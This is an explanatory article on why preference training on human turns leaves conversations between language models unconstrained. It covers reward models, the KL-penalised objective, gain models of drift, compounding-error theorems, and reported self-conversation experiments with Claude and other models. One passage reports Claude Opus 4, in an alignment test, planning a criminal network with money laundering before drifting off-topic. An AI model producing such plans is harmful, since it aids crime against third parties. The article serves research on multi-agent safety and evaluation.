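# What training on human-facing turns leaves unconstrained when language models talk to each other

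## How assistants are trained on human turns, and what changes when the other party is a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these programs into assistants by training them further. A central part of that work is preference training, which makes a model more likely to give replies that human or AI judges prefer. Standard preference training starts from messages that people wrote, or from messages written to resemble them. A reply to such a message is a human-facing turn.

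Assistants now also exchange messages with each other. In Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, one model instance delegates parts of a job to others, and Epoch AI, in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), expected such arrangements to become nearly universal. Researchers also connect two copies of a model and let them talk without a task. People disagree about how far training on human-facing turns governs these exchanges. One view is that it leaves a gap, because each model's reply becomes the other's input, and a tendency too slight to notice in one reply can build up over many. The opposing view is that preference training gives a model a settled character, which carries over from conversations with people to conversations with models. Both views depend on what behavior the training rewards, and in response to which inputs.

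### Turns, roles and replies

A conversation consists of turns, each a single message from one party. Before the model replies, software labels each turn so far with a role and joins them all into one string of text, called the context. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three traditional roles. The system role holds background instructions that the person using the assistant does not normally see, the user role holds that person's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. The string ends with a marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues from there.

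None of the three roles is meant for another model. An engineer who connects two assistants usually puts each one's replies in the other's user role, where a person's messages would normally go.

At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Together, these steps define a probability distribution over whole replies, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of reply $y$ given context $x$. Training shifts this distribution. For example, a model has a tendency to flatter if it gives flattering replies more probability than some model chosen as the standard does.

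Instruction tuning comes before preference training and teaches the model to imitate sample replies. Lambert explains that engineers usually mask the user's side at this stage, so that only errors in predicting the assistant's text count. The user's words still influence the reply, but the model gets no practice in producing them.

### Preference training, step by step

Engineers first collect prompts. For InstructGPT, the model whose training method ChatGPT followed, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to learn what judges prefer and 31,000 for the final optimisation. The model writes two or more replies to each prompt, and a judge picks the best one.

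A second network, the reward model, then learns to predict those choices. It outputs a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and a reply, and the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability that a judge prefers the first reply:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

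The predicted probability that the judge prefers one reply to the other depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Engineers fit the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the comparisons, where $y_c$ is the reply the judge chose and $y_r$ is the one the judge rejected.

Last comes the optimisation of the assistant itself, which the literature calls the policy. In the form that *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) gives, with the symbols adapted, the quantity to maximise is

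$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets is the average reward of the model's replies to prompt $x$. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution over replies has moved from that of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty counts. Without the penalty, the optimiser would tend to find poor replies that score well, since the reward model only approximates what people want.

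At the maximum, the probability of a reply is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so when $\beta$ is small, training can amplify a slight preference. Suppose that judges choose the warmer of two otherwise equal replies 52 times in 100, a preference too slight to notice in a single comparison. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the warmer reply then scores 0.08 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a fully optimised model would multiply the original odds of the warmer reply over the other by 2.2.

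The outermost part of the formula, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}$, matters most for conversations between models. It averages both the reward and the penalty over prompts from a fixed dataset $D$, so a kind of context that never occurs in $D$ contributes to neither. The model's behaviour in such a context depends on how its training on the contexts in $D$ generalises.

The reply $y$ also has no influence on the next $x$. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world. When a thermostat switches on the heater, for example, the next temperature reading is higher. Lambert points out that standard preference training has no such transitions. The model gets a prompt, produces a reply and receives a score, and the episode ends. Two replies that read equally well get the same reward, even if one would lead to a strange conversation ten turns later.

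The objective does not guarantee that a model's character carries over outside $D$, but this does not show that models behave badly there. Lambert reports that preference training generalises across domains far better than instruction tuning, which is some support for the idea that character does carry over.

### Training over several turns

Putting longer conversations into $D$ helps only in part, because the earlier turns are still fixed text. A bigger change is to let the conversation run on during training. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argued that rewarding one reply at a time makes assistants passive, since a clarifying question looks worse than an answer until the later turns come in. They scored each reply by the conversation it leads to:

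$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\big[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup f \mid g)\big]$$

Here $m_j$ is the reply at turn $j$, $t_{1:j}$ the conversation up to and including it, $f$ a possible continuation, $g$ the user's goal, and $R^*$ a score for the whole conversation. The reply now affects later inputs, and the training counts that effect. Real people would be too expensive for this, so GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user, and the look-ahead was at most three turns in the comparison of settings. In a trial with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6%. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that other systems, including SWEET-RL and UserRL, also train against simulated users.

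A simulated user is already a language model, though one instructed to resemble a person, and replies to it still count as human-facing turns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users and changed nothing else. One simulated user was a model told to play a user, and another was a model fine-tuned on real user messages from WildChat, a corpus of conversations between people and chatbots.

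When 283 people then tried the assistants on writing tasks, the one trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons against the assistant it started from, which is no measurable gain. The one trained with the simulator built from human messages won 58.1%. This difference did not show up in tests with the role-playing model, where AI judges gave the first assistant 88.5 out of 100 and the second 88.7. In tests with the simulator built from human messages, the scores were 72.9 and 82.5. Suh and colleagues attribute the first assistant's failure to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use.

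The shift in this experiment was from models to people. The same data are more encouraging about the reverse case, where an assistant trained on people talks to a model. The assistant trained on the human-derived simulator did at least as well with every role-playing model as the assistants trained on those models, though it had never interacted with them before. That favours the view that good habits carry over, but the test was mild because the conversations stopped after at most five exchanges and the partner always had a goal to pursue.

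### The closed loop

Remove the goal and the person, and what remains is a closed loop: an arrangement in which each model's output becomes the next model's input, with nothing new from outside. Two lines describe it, repeated for as long as the experimenter likes:

```
a = sample(model_A, transcript);  transcript += a
b = sample(model_B, transcript);  transcript += b
```

After the opening prompt, every context consists of earlier replies, so the inputs come from the two models' own distributions rather than from $D$. Any habit in the replies therefore appears in the inputs too. Whether the habit grows or fades depends on the gain, the factor by which one turn multiplies a deviation already present in the conversation.

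A human user would interrupt this. People bring new facts and wishes to the conversation, get bored or impatient, object when a reply is wrong, and eventually leave. Models told to play users do rather little of this.

Ending a conversation is the clearest case. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested whether simulated users ended conversations where the real user had. A model fine-tuned on real user messages had an F1 score of 63.5, where 100 is perfect agreement and both missed and false endings lower the score. Ordinary assistants scored between 1.4 and 15.3, even though their instructions told them how to end the exchange. They were also poor at acting like a user who wants something. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played a user who had asked a question, and the other party claimed not to know the answer and asked for it, GPT-4o reverted to the assistant's role and tried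 to answer about 61% of the time. In simulated coding and mathematics sessions, it almost never made a demand that wasn't in its instructions (1.1%, against 43.8% for the fine-tuned user model).

An assistant also gets less correction when the other party is a model. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 models playing the same role. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for the people. The models gave more information up front and used less accusatory language. The same customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with model customers.

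These studies measured models imitating people, which differs from two assistants speaking as themselves. Several of the models are now old, and the people in the customer-service study were also playing roles. Still, greater ability alone does not seem to solve the problem. Suh and colleagues found that larger role-playing models made no better training partners, and Zhou and colleagues found no reliable link between general capability and resemblance to human users. A second model can add outside information to the conversation if it has access to some, for example by running a program and passing on the error message.

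### Whether models can tell the two kinds of input apart

Replacing a person with a model would matter less if their messages were indistinguishable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a direct test of whether the two can be told apart. The testers had a model summarise the user's persona and each of the user's messages in recorded Claude Code sessions. A generator model then expanded each summary into a full message, using the persona and the preceding replies. A judge model received the real and synthetic transcripts as a pair and estimated the probability that each contained the human's turns. The same model served as generator and judge each time.

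More capable models told the two apart more accurately. *Section 7*, an outside summary of that part of the card, gives scores relative to chance of 0.35 for Mythos Preview, 0.19 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −0.01 for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Because each model judged its own imitations, the rise means that detection has improved faster than imitation. Mythos Preview was also better at imitation, using more human marks such as typos, long path names and unexplained commands. Haiku 4.5 mistook many of these marks for signs of AI writing.

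Human and model-written messages therefore differ, and the stronger models can detect the difference. The synthetic messages were deliberate imitations built from summaries of real ones, so text that a model writes in its own voice probably differs even more from human text. In tests by Naous and colleagues, Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, rated real users' opening messages 90% likely to be human on average, and those of assistants playing users between 0 and 3%. Neither test measured how models behave towards the text, so a model may recognise another model's writing and still treat it exactly as it would treat a person's.

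### "Trained only on human turns"

Describing assistants as trained on human turns is a simplification, and by 2026 a rough one. Many of the judges in preference training are models. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for Mythos Preview, alongside public text, and employs crowd workers to choose between replies. Laboratories also train models to work with other agents. In August 2025, Epoch AI described the coordination in Anthropic's Claude Research, a product in which a lead agent directs several others, as still relying on hand-written prompts that specified even how many agents to start. It forecast that laboratories would soon train models to make such choices themselves. Outsiders cannot easily judge what share of training now has a model as the other party because, as Lambert notes, the developers of the leading models have not released full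 details of how they train them.

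## How a small tendency can grow when each reply becomes the next input

In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander uses pictures to explain how a small bias can grow. Users had asked ChatGPT to copy an image exactly, then fed each copy back with the same request. The copies were never exact, and after many rounds the people in the pictures had become caricatures of black people, whoever they had been at the start. Alexander thinks the model has a very slight bias towards adding diversity to images, which nobody would notice in one picture but which accumulates when the model works on its own output. He thinks conversations between two copies of Claude drift for the same reason, though he calls this "just a theory".

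### The argument in premises

Applied to conversations between models, the argument runs as follows.

1. Preference training leaves small tendencies in a model's replies, meaning slight departures from the character its developers intended.
2. In a closed loop, each reply becomes part of the next input.
3. When a model receives an input that shows such a tendency, its reply shows the tendency more strongly.
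4. Nothing else in the loop weakens the tendency between one reply and the next.
5. *Therefore* a tendency too slight to notice in one reply can come to dominate a long conversation.
6. Training on human-facing turns does not score what happens to a tendency over successive replies between models.
7. *Therefore* nothing in that training rules the growth out.

Premise 1, that small tendencies exist, is hard to dispute, since a preference of 52 to 48 among judges can double the odds of a warmer reply. Premise 2 is true by the definition of a closed loop. Premise 6 holds for standard preference training, but fails to the extent that developers let models talk to each other at length during training. Premises 3 and 4 are the doubtful ones. Both concern the size of an effect, so a numerical model helps in assessing them.

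### The gain

Let $d(t)$ be the share of message $t$ that goes to something the developers did not intend, such as praise for the other party. It lies between 0 and 1. The simplest assumption is that each reply multiplies the share by a constant $g$, the gain:

$$d(t+1) = g\, d(t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d(t) = g^t\, d(0)$$

The deviation grows exponentially if the gain is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The table starts from a deviation of 0.01 and compares a loop with a gain of 1.15, a loop with a gain of 0.9, and a conversation in which a model with a gain of 1.15 alternates with a person who halves the deviation on each of their turns.

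| Turns | Gain 1.15 | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1.15, with a person halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0115 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |
| 10 | 0.0405 | 0.0035 | 0.0006 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.0004 | below 0.00001 |

After 30 turns, one loop consists mostly of praise and the other contains almost none, but after one turn they differ by 0.25 percentage points (1.15% versus 0.90% praise). If every sentence is an independent sample, a tester would need to count about 25,000 sentences from each model to detect that difference with the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference). Replies to neutral questions would not help, because both models start at 1%.

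Writing the deviation into the transcript reduces the number of sentences the test needs. If 20% of the sentences in the previous message are praise, the two models' replies would be 23% and 18% praise, and about 1,000 sentences from each model would be enough to tell them apart. This assumes that the gain is the same at 20% as at 1%, which may not be true.

When two different models talk, their gains multiply. If model A multiplies the deviation by 1.3 and model B multiplies it by 0.7, a full round has a gain of 0.91 and the deviation dies out. If model B's gain is 0.9 instead, the round has a gain of 1.17 and the deviation grows, even though it would shrink between two copies of model B, where a round has a gain of 0.81. Control theory has a general result of this kind: if two systems are each stable alone, the loop that connects them is stable whenever the product of their gains is below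 1. A loop that doesn't meet this condition may still be stable.

The person in the table halves the deviation at each turn, which is a gain of 0.5, so each pair of turns has a gain of 1.15 × 0.5 = 0.575. Any reduction of more than 13% would be enough to keep the deviation from growing in this example. If the model produces four replies between interventions, halving the deviation still shrinks it overall, with a gain of 0.87 per cycle. With five replies, the gain is 1.006 and the deviation slowly grows. Someone who reads only the final result of a long exchange between agents corrects nothing along the way.

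### Saturation and stable states

A share cannot exceed 1, and a constant gain of 1.15 would push it past 1 at turn 33. So the gain has to fall as the deviation $d$ grows. A message already full of praise leaves little room for more. If the gain is $1.15 - 0.3d$, it equals 1 when $d = 0.5$, and growth stops there. A conversation that starts at 0.9 has a gain of 0.88 and falls back towards 0.5. This makes 0.5 a stable state that conversations approach from both sides.

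Real conversations can settle into an attractor state, which is a topic, style or pattern that they reach from many starting points and then stay in. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that conversations end in bounded regions of this kind, which differ for each model, but they describe the long-run dynamics as poorly understood.

Near its stable state, a loop recovers from small disturbances. In the example, a small deviation from 0.5 shrinks by 15% each turn. An experimenter who saw only this recovery might conclude that the model keeps its character, even though the conversation has settled into being half praise.

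The multiplicative model also leaves something out. A reply can add a little of the tendency even when the input has none. If every reply adds $b$, then

$$d(t+1) = g\, d(t) + b$$

and for a positive gain below 1 the deviation settles at $b/(1-g)$. With $b = 0.01$ and $g = 0.9$ this is 0.1, ten times what any single reply adds. With a gain of exactly 1 the deviation rises by 0.01 every turn until it saturates. That probably describes the image-copying case better than amplification does, since each copy keeps the earlier changes and adds one more. Premise 3 is thus stronger than the argument needs. A loop can make a slight tendency conspicuous without amplifying it, provided the models preserve most of what they receive.

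### Experiments on carry-over

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used arithmetic to test whether models continue a fault in their context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, they gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to words and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed the effect too. Because the researchers set the history, they could separate this effect from the ordinary difficulty of a long context.

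On the same task, a model's first reply revealed little about how reliable it would be over many turns. Nearly all the models in the main comparison were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models attend more to the task than to the pattern of the text, and software removes the earlier reasoning from the context. If the first explanation is right, training can reduce how much a tendency grows from reply to reply, even if nobody designed it for conversations between models. But the result may not extend to a conversation without a task, which, unlike a sum, has no correct answer to return to.

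Carry-over is also weaker than amplification, because an error in the history can make another error more likely without making each turn worse than the last. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) estimated how much carries over. They asked three open models runs of related questions and marked each answer for a behaviour such as refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They then compared the probability of the behaviour after an answer that showed it with the probability after an answer that did not. The difference, which corresponds to the gain, averaged 0.31 over six datasets. At that gain, 3% of a deviation would remain after three turns. For refusal, the difference was just under 0.6.

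These figures suggest that the tendency fades, but there are reasons for caution. A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the method could not have detected amplification. Neighbouring questions were also similar, which may partly explain consecutive refusals. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, the carry-over weakened. They also fixed the questions in advance, so a strange answer could not lead to a strange question, whereas in a closed loop it can.

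Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, used a measure that could have grown from turn to turn. At each turn they computed the KL divergence $D_t$ between a model's predictions and those of GPT-4.1, which served as the standard of staying on task. They fitted the change from one turn to the next with a straight line:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t + \text{noise}$$

The slope $b$ equals $g - 1$, so when it is negative, the gain $g$ is below 1 and the divergence settles around $-a/b$. The slope was negative for every model they fitted. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders of the goal lowered the average divergence by 6 to 12%.

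Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative slopes as a restoring force, but the data support that reading less than they may seem to. Without reminders, the slopes for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B were −0.96 and −1.05, and the line explained 49% of the variation in both cases. If the numbers were drawn independently at every turn, the slope would be −1 and the line would explain 50%. So the divergence barely carried over from turn to turn in these short runs, and no restoring force was needed to pull it back. The results are still evidence against steady accumulation, at least when the conversation has a goal and one side follows a script.

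### What the gain depends on

When a model's output becomes its next input, the result depends on the task. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, repeatedly fed a model its own output with the same instruction. The texts settled into a cluster of similar meanings when the instruction was to paraphrase, but wandered without settling when it was to negate. The first input can also matter. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, mention a demonstration by Fort (2023) that connected GPT-4V, which reads images, to the image generator DALL-E 3. The loop was stable for some first inputs and unstable for others.

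So a model's gain varies with the tendency, the task, the partner and the stage of the conversation. Tacheny also warns that the classical stability theorems assume conditions that nobody can verify for language models. A gain measured in one loop is therefore a weak basis for predicting how another will behave.

In free conversation, the topic seems to have some of the effect that the instruction had for Tacheny. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles its usual assistant character, using conversations of up to 15 turns in which other models played the users. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on this scale, but only 10% of the variation in how the score changed from the previous reply. Technical questions and requests for bounded tasks kept the model in character. Emotional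 disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away from that character.

In a closed loop, the other model writes that latest message. This is a plausible mechanism for premise 3, because a reply that drifts towards introspection can prompt an answer that drifts too. If the latest message matters more than the character of earlier replies, one practical request could also reverse most of the drift.

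### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Imitation learning, an older field, has theorems about learners that create their own inputs. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying a teacher's recorded choices. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors can compound because the program's actions influence which situations it meets next. For example, a program might learn to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings never show the car at the edge of the road, so if the program makes a mistake and ends up there, it has no example to copy.

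Suppose the program errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the teacher visits, and a task has $T$ steps that cost at most 1 each. A first error at step $t$ can spoil that step and every later one. Summing over all the steps at which the first error might occur gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the bound without the factor of one half. Writing $J$ for total expected cost, $\pi$ for the learner and $\pi^*$ for the teacher, it is

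$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

The bound changes if the program errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations that *it* reaches:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon T$$

$u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. With $u = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 30$, the extra cost is at most 0.03, whereas the quadratic bound is 0.9. Some problems do show quadratic growth. In an example by Kääriäinen (2006) that Ross and colleagues cite, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, and the expected number of mistakes works out to about 0.46 for the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$.

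Still, $\varepsilon T^2$ is a worst case, in which the learner never recovers from a mistake and does as badly as possible at every remaining step. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that the extra error can grow at most in proportion to $T$, even when the learner trains only on situations the teacher encountered. This holds if the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, one network capable of copying the teacher handles every step, and training uses logarithmic loss, the usual measure of error in language modelling. If the teacher's choices vary, as people's replies do, quadratic growth is unavoidable in some problems. Growth becomes linear again when mistakes are recoverable in a suitable sense.

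Preference training is only partly analogous. The model practises on its own replies, but the turns before them are fixed text. In *Regressing the Relative Future*, Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) identify this as the problem Ross and colleagues described, because in use the model has to continue conversations that its own earlier replies have influenced. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on whole conversations that it generated with a simulated user, and it beat models trained on fixed histories, especially in later turns. In long conversations it also did better than a model almost nine times its size. However, their simulated user stood in for a person. Two assistants talking to each other face a further mismatch, because the partner's messages also differ from those in the training data.

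The analogy has other limits. An open conversation has no teacher whose next reply would define the correct answer, and no agreed penalty for each turn, so the formula cannot predict how far two models will drift. A language model has also been trained on nearly every kind of text before preference training begins, so it is less likely than the steering program to respond badly in an unfamiliar situation. The theorems still show that a model that performs well on other people's contexts may not perform well on contexts it helps to create.

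### Three meanings of "unconstrained"

The claim that training leaves conversations between models unconstrained could mean that nobody optimises them, nobody measures them, or nothing bounds them. The argument affects each of these claims differently.

Standard preference training gives no reward for a low gain (the factor by which a tendency grows or shrinks with each reply) and no penalty for a high one. Two models with gains of 0.9 and 1.15 could earn practically the same score. This is less true of training on longer simulated conversations, to the extent that the simulated partner resembles another assistant.

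The gain model shows why tests of single replies are a poor substitute for measuring conversations between models, but it doesn't show whether developers make those measurements. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation. Within a few months that claim was too broad, because Anthropic had reported on conversations between copies of Claude.

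The argument also supports the claim about bounds, if a bound means a guarantee that the conversation stays near the intended character. Saturation limits how large a deviation can get, but it does not determine where the conversation will settle. The KL penalty in preference training does not provide the guarantee either. If it held the divergence from the starting model to 0.01 for every reply in every possible context, the probability of any given outcome could shift by at most 7 percentage points in a single reply. Divergences add up over a conversation, so after 30 replies the limit would be 39 points. Actual training does not guarantee even these limits, because it penalizes the average divergence over prompts in the dataset.

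Conversations between models can be stable even if training doesn't guarantee it. A gain below 1 learned from human-facing turns would be enough if it carried over. These turns do influence the gain, because people are sometimes effusive, angry or strange, and judges choose among replies to them. If judges prefer calm replies when a user is effusive, the model learns to damp effusiveness, and may do the same with another model. If they prefer replies that are slightly more enthusiastic than the user, the model learns a gain slightly above 1. This would rarely matter with people, because most of them don't answer praise with even more praise.

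In their discussion of destabilising dynamics, Hammond and colleagues also describe feedback loops that can "amplify or dampen" behaviour in groups of agents, which they treat as non-linear dynamical systems. One remedy they consider is to pause the interaction when a system leaves its normal range, which would serve the same purpose as the person who halves the deviation. They also warn that small changes can cause abrupt shifts, and the gain model gives a simple example. Over 200 turns, a deviation of 0.01 falls to 0.0002 with a gain of 0.98, but rises to about 0.5 with a gain of 1.02. A developer could raise the gain from below 1 to above 1 with a minor update to a model and see no difference in its individual replies.

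## Two copies of Claude left to talk, 2025 to 2026

In a self-conversation, two instances of the same model talk to each other, with no training involved. Anthropic reported the best-known series in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document describing the company's tests of the model. The testers connected two instances of Opus 4 and gave them a minimal prompt, such as "You have complete freedom". Nobody set a task or joined the conversation afterwards.

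In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the two instances quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and their messages became spiritual or poetic. By turn 30, most conversations were about cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training.

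The theme was uniform across 200 conversations. "Consciousness" occurred in every transcript, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one. Emoji use varied much more. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji, about nine-tenths of all the spirals in the set.

The spiritual phase took time to develop. When the testers let the models end the conversation, the models stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the emoji and the silence. Someone who read only these shorter conversations would have seen friendly, philosophical discussion.

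Opus 4 also reached the same state when it had something to do, though much less often. In automated alignment tests, an auditor gave it a task or a role, sometimes a harmful one, and about 13% of these interactions reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns. In one of them, Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network with cryptocurrency laundering and dead drops, and ended with fragments about a gateless gate.

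In *Claude Finds God*, an interview about these tests, Bowman and Fish described how a conversation about almost anything can end up there. The models reach a natural stopping point, thank each other for the discussion, and continue from those thanks.

### The repetition in April 2026

Eleven months later, Anthropic repeated the experiment for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview and included earlier generations of Claude. The testers ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each model, using different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

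Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself (50%), Opus 4.6 the performative aspects of the exchange (46%), and Mythos Preview uncertainty (50%). The uncertainty category makes the shift away from consciousness look larger than it was, because Mythos Preview's uncertainty is about its own experience. In a sample opening, it asks the other instance what its experience is like right now and requests an unrehearsed answer. Another classifier might well have labeled that opening as being about consciousness.

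The endings changed more clearly. Anthropic here defined the bliss ending as long sequences of all-caps affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji. It occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. Each model had 200 conversations, so a count of zero means that the model's true rate in this set-up is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

Other endings replaced it. Sonnet 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 66% of conversations, and Opus 4.6 did so in 57%. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with the two instances going in circles about their inability to finish. In one, they wrote a sonnet together and then spent many turns saying goodbye. One promised not to answer the next symbol, and the other thanked it and claimed the last word, but a turtle emoji still followed.

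Training removed one end state, intentionally or not, but the conversations still did not keep developing. Anthropic observed a lack of direction in all the models. Some pairs invented a small task at the start but drifted from it within a few turns. The models' behavior also did not change steadily from one generation to the next. Opus 4.1 used an average of 1,306 emoji per conversation and Opus 4.5 only 0.2, yet Opus 4.6 ended most of its conversations in emoji. Anthropic gave no cause for these shifts, which look more like side effects of other training changes than deliberate choices.

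Mythos Preview's ending is the easiest to connect with behaviour towards people. In ordinary chats, testers noticed that the model tends to wind conversations down, or try for a final word, earlier than the user expects. This does little harm with a person, who either leaves or asks something else. If both parties have the habit and the software makes each of them answer, they keep saying goodbye indefinitely. This is close to what the argument about gain predicts, which is that a mild tendency in human-facing turns takes over a conversation between copies.

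### Whether the bliss ending has really gone

The contents list of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has no section on self-conversations. Newer evidence from outside the company conflicts with the April figures. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models from six developers talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Four of the seven settled into spiritual bliss within the first half of the conversation. One was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the generation in which Anthropic found no such endings.

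Chance cannot explain the difference, but the definitions might. Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a judge model assign each stretch of conversation to one of six ordered phases, and counted the last two, "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression", as bliss. They could therefore count an exchange of single symbols as bliss where Anthropic would call it an emoji collapse. They could also count quiet meditative prose, which Anthropic might not, since it described the state as effusive. The six phases also came from earlier work on the bliss state, so the judge had no category for a conversation that took a different course.

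Anthropic's prompts were also plainer than those of Lopez-Sola and colleagues, who told each model that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent and invited it to explore any topic that "calls to you". Their sample was small, with five conversations per model in the main comparison.

The finding does not rest entirely on the judge. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues converted the messages into numerical representations of their meaning, the bliss conversations ended in a region of their own. The safest conclusion is that the loud version of the ending has gone from newer Claude models, and that a quieter relative survives in at least one of them under an inviting prompt. This is a little surprising for Sonnet 4.5, whose habit of changing the subject when a conversation becomes too agreeable prompted a post called *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?*

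### Models from other companies

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* (aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan, February 2026) makes the widest comparison. In its standard test, a model talked to itself for 30 turns, with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and one of five open-ended starting prompts. Each model ended in roughly the same state with all five prompts. The table combines these results with those of Lopez-Sola and colleagues. The GPT-4o entry comes from two readers of the post, one of whom ran about 30 conversations.

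| Model | Developer | Where its self-conversations went | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Designing systems and procedures, in numbered versions | aryaj and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Repeated bullet points, often about technology and AI | readers of the February post |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | Ecstatic strings of invented words | aryaj and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Self-awareness, then goodbyes and blank messages | aryaj and colleagues |
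| OLMo 3.1 Instruct | Allen Institute for AI | No single state: varied topics, some goodbye loops | aryaj and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | Spiritual bliss | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | Spiritual bliss | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | Spiritual bliss | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | Mostly stayed in phases before bliss | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |
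| GPT-4.1 nano | OpenAI | Mostly stayed in phases before bliss | Lopez-Sola and colleagues |

Spiritual bliss therefore occurs in some models besides Claude, but not in all. GPT-5.2's conversations show an assistant's habits continuing when there is no user to help. Each instance offers to tailor a plan if the other will supply some details. In one run, an instance objected that it had no job to describe, and the other made up the missing details and went on planning. When the starting prompt was to talk about climbing, both instances offered coaching, and they ended by repeating the same few sentences about how difficulty grades vary from gym to gym.

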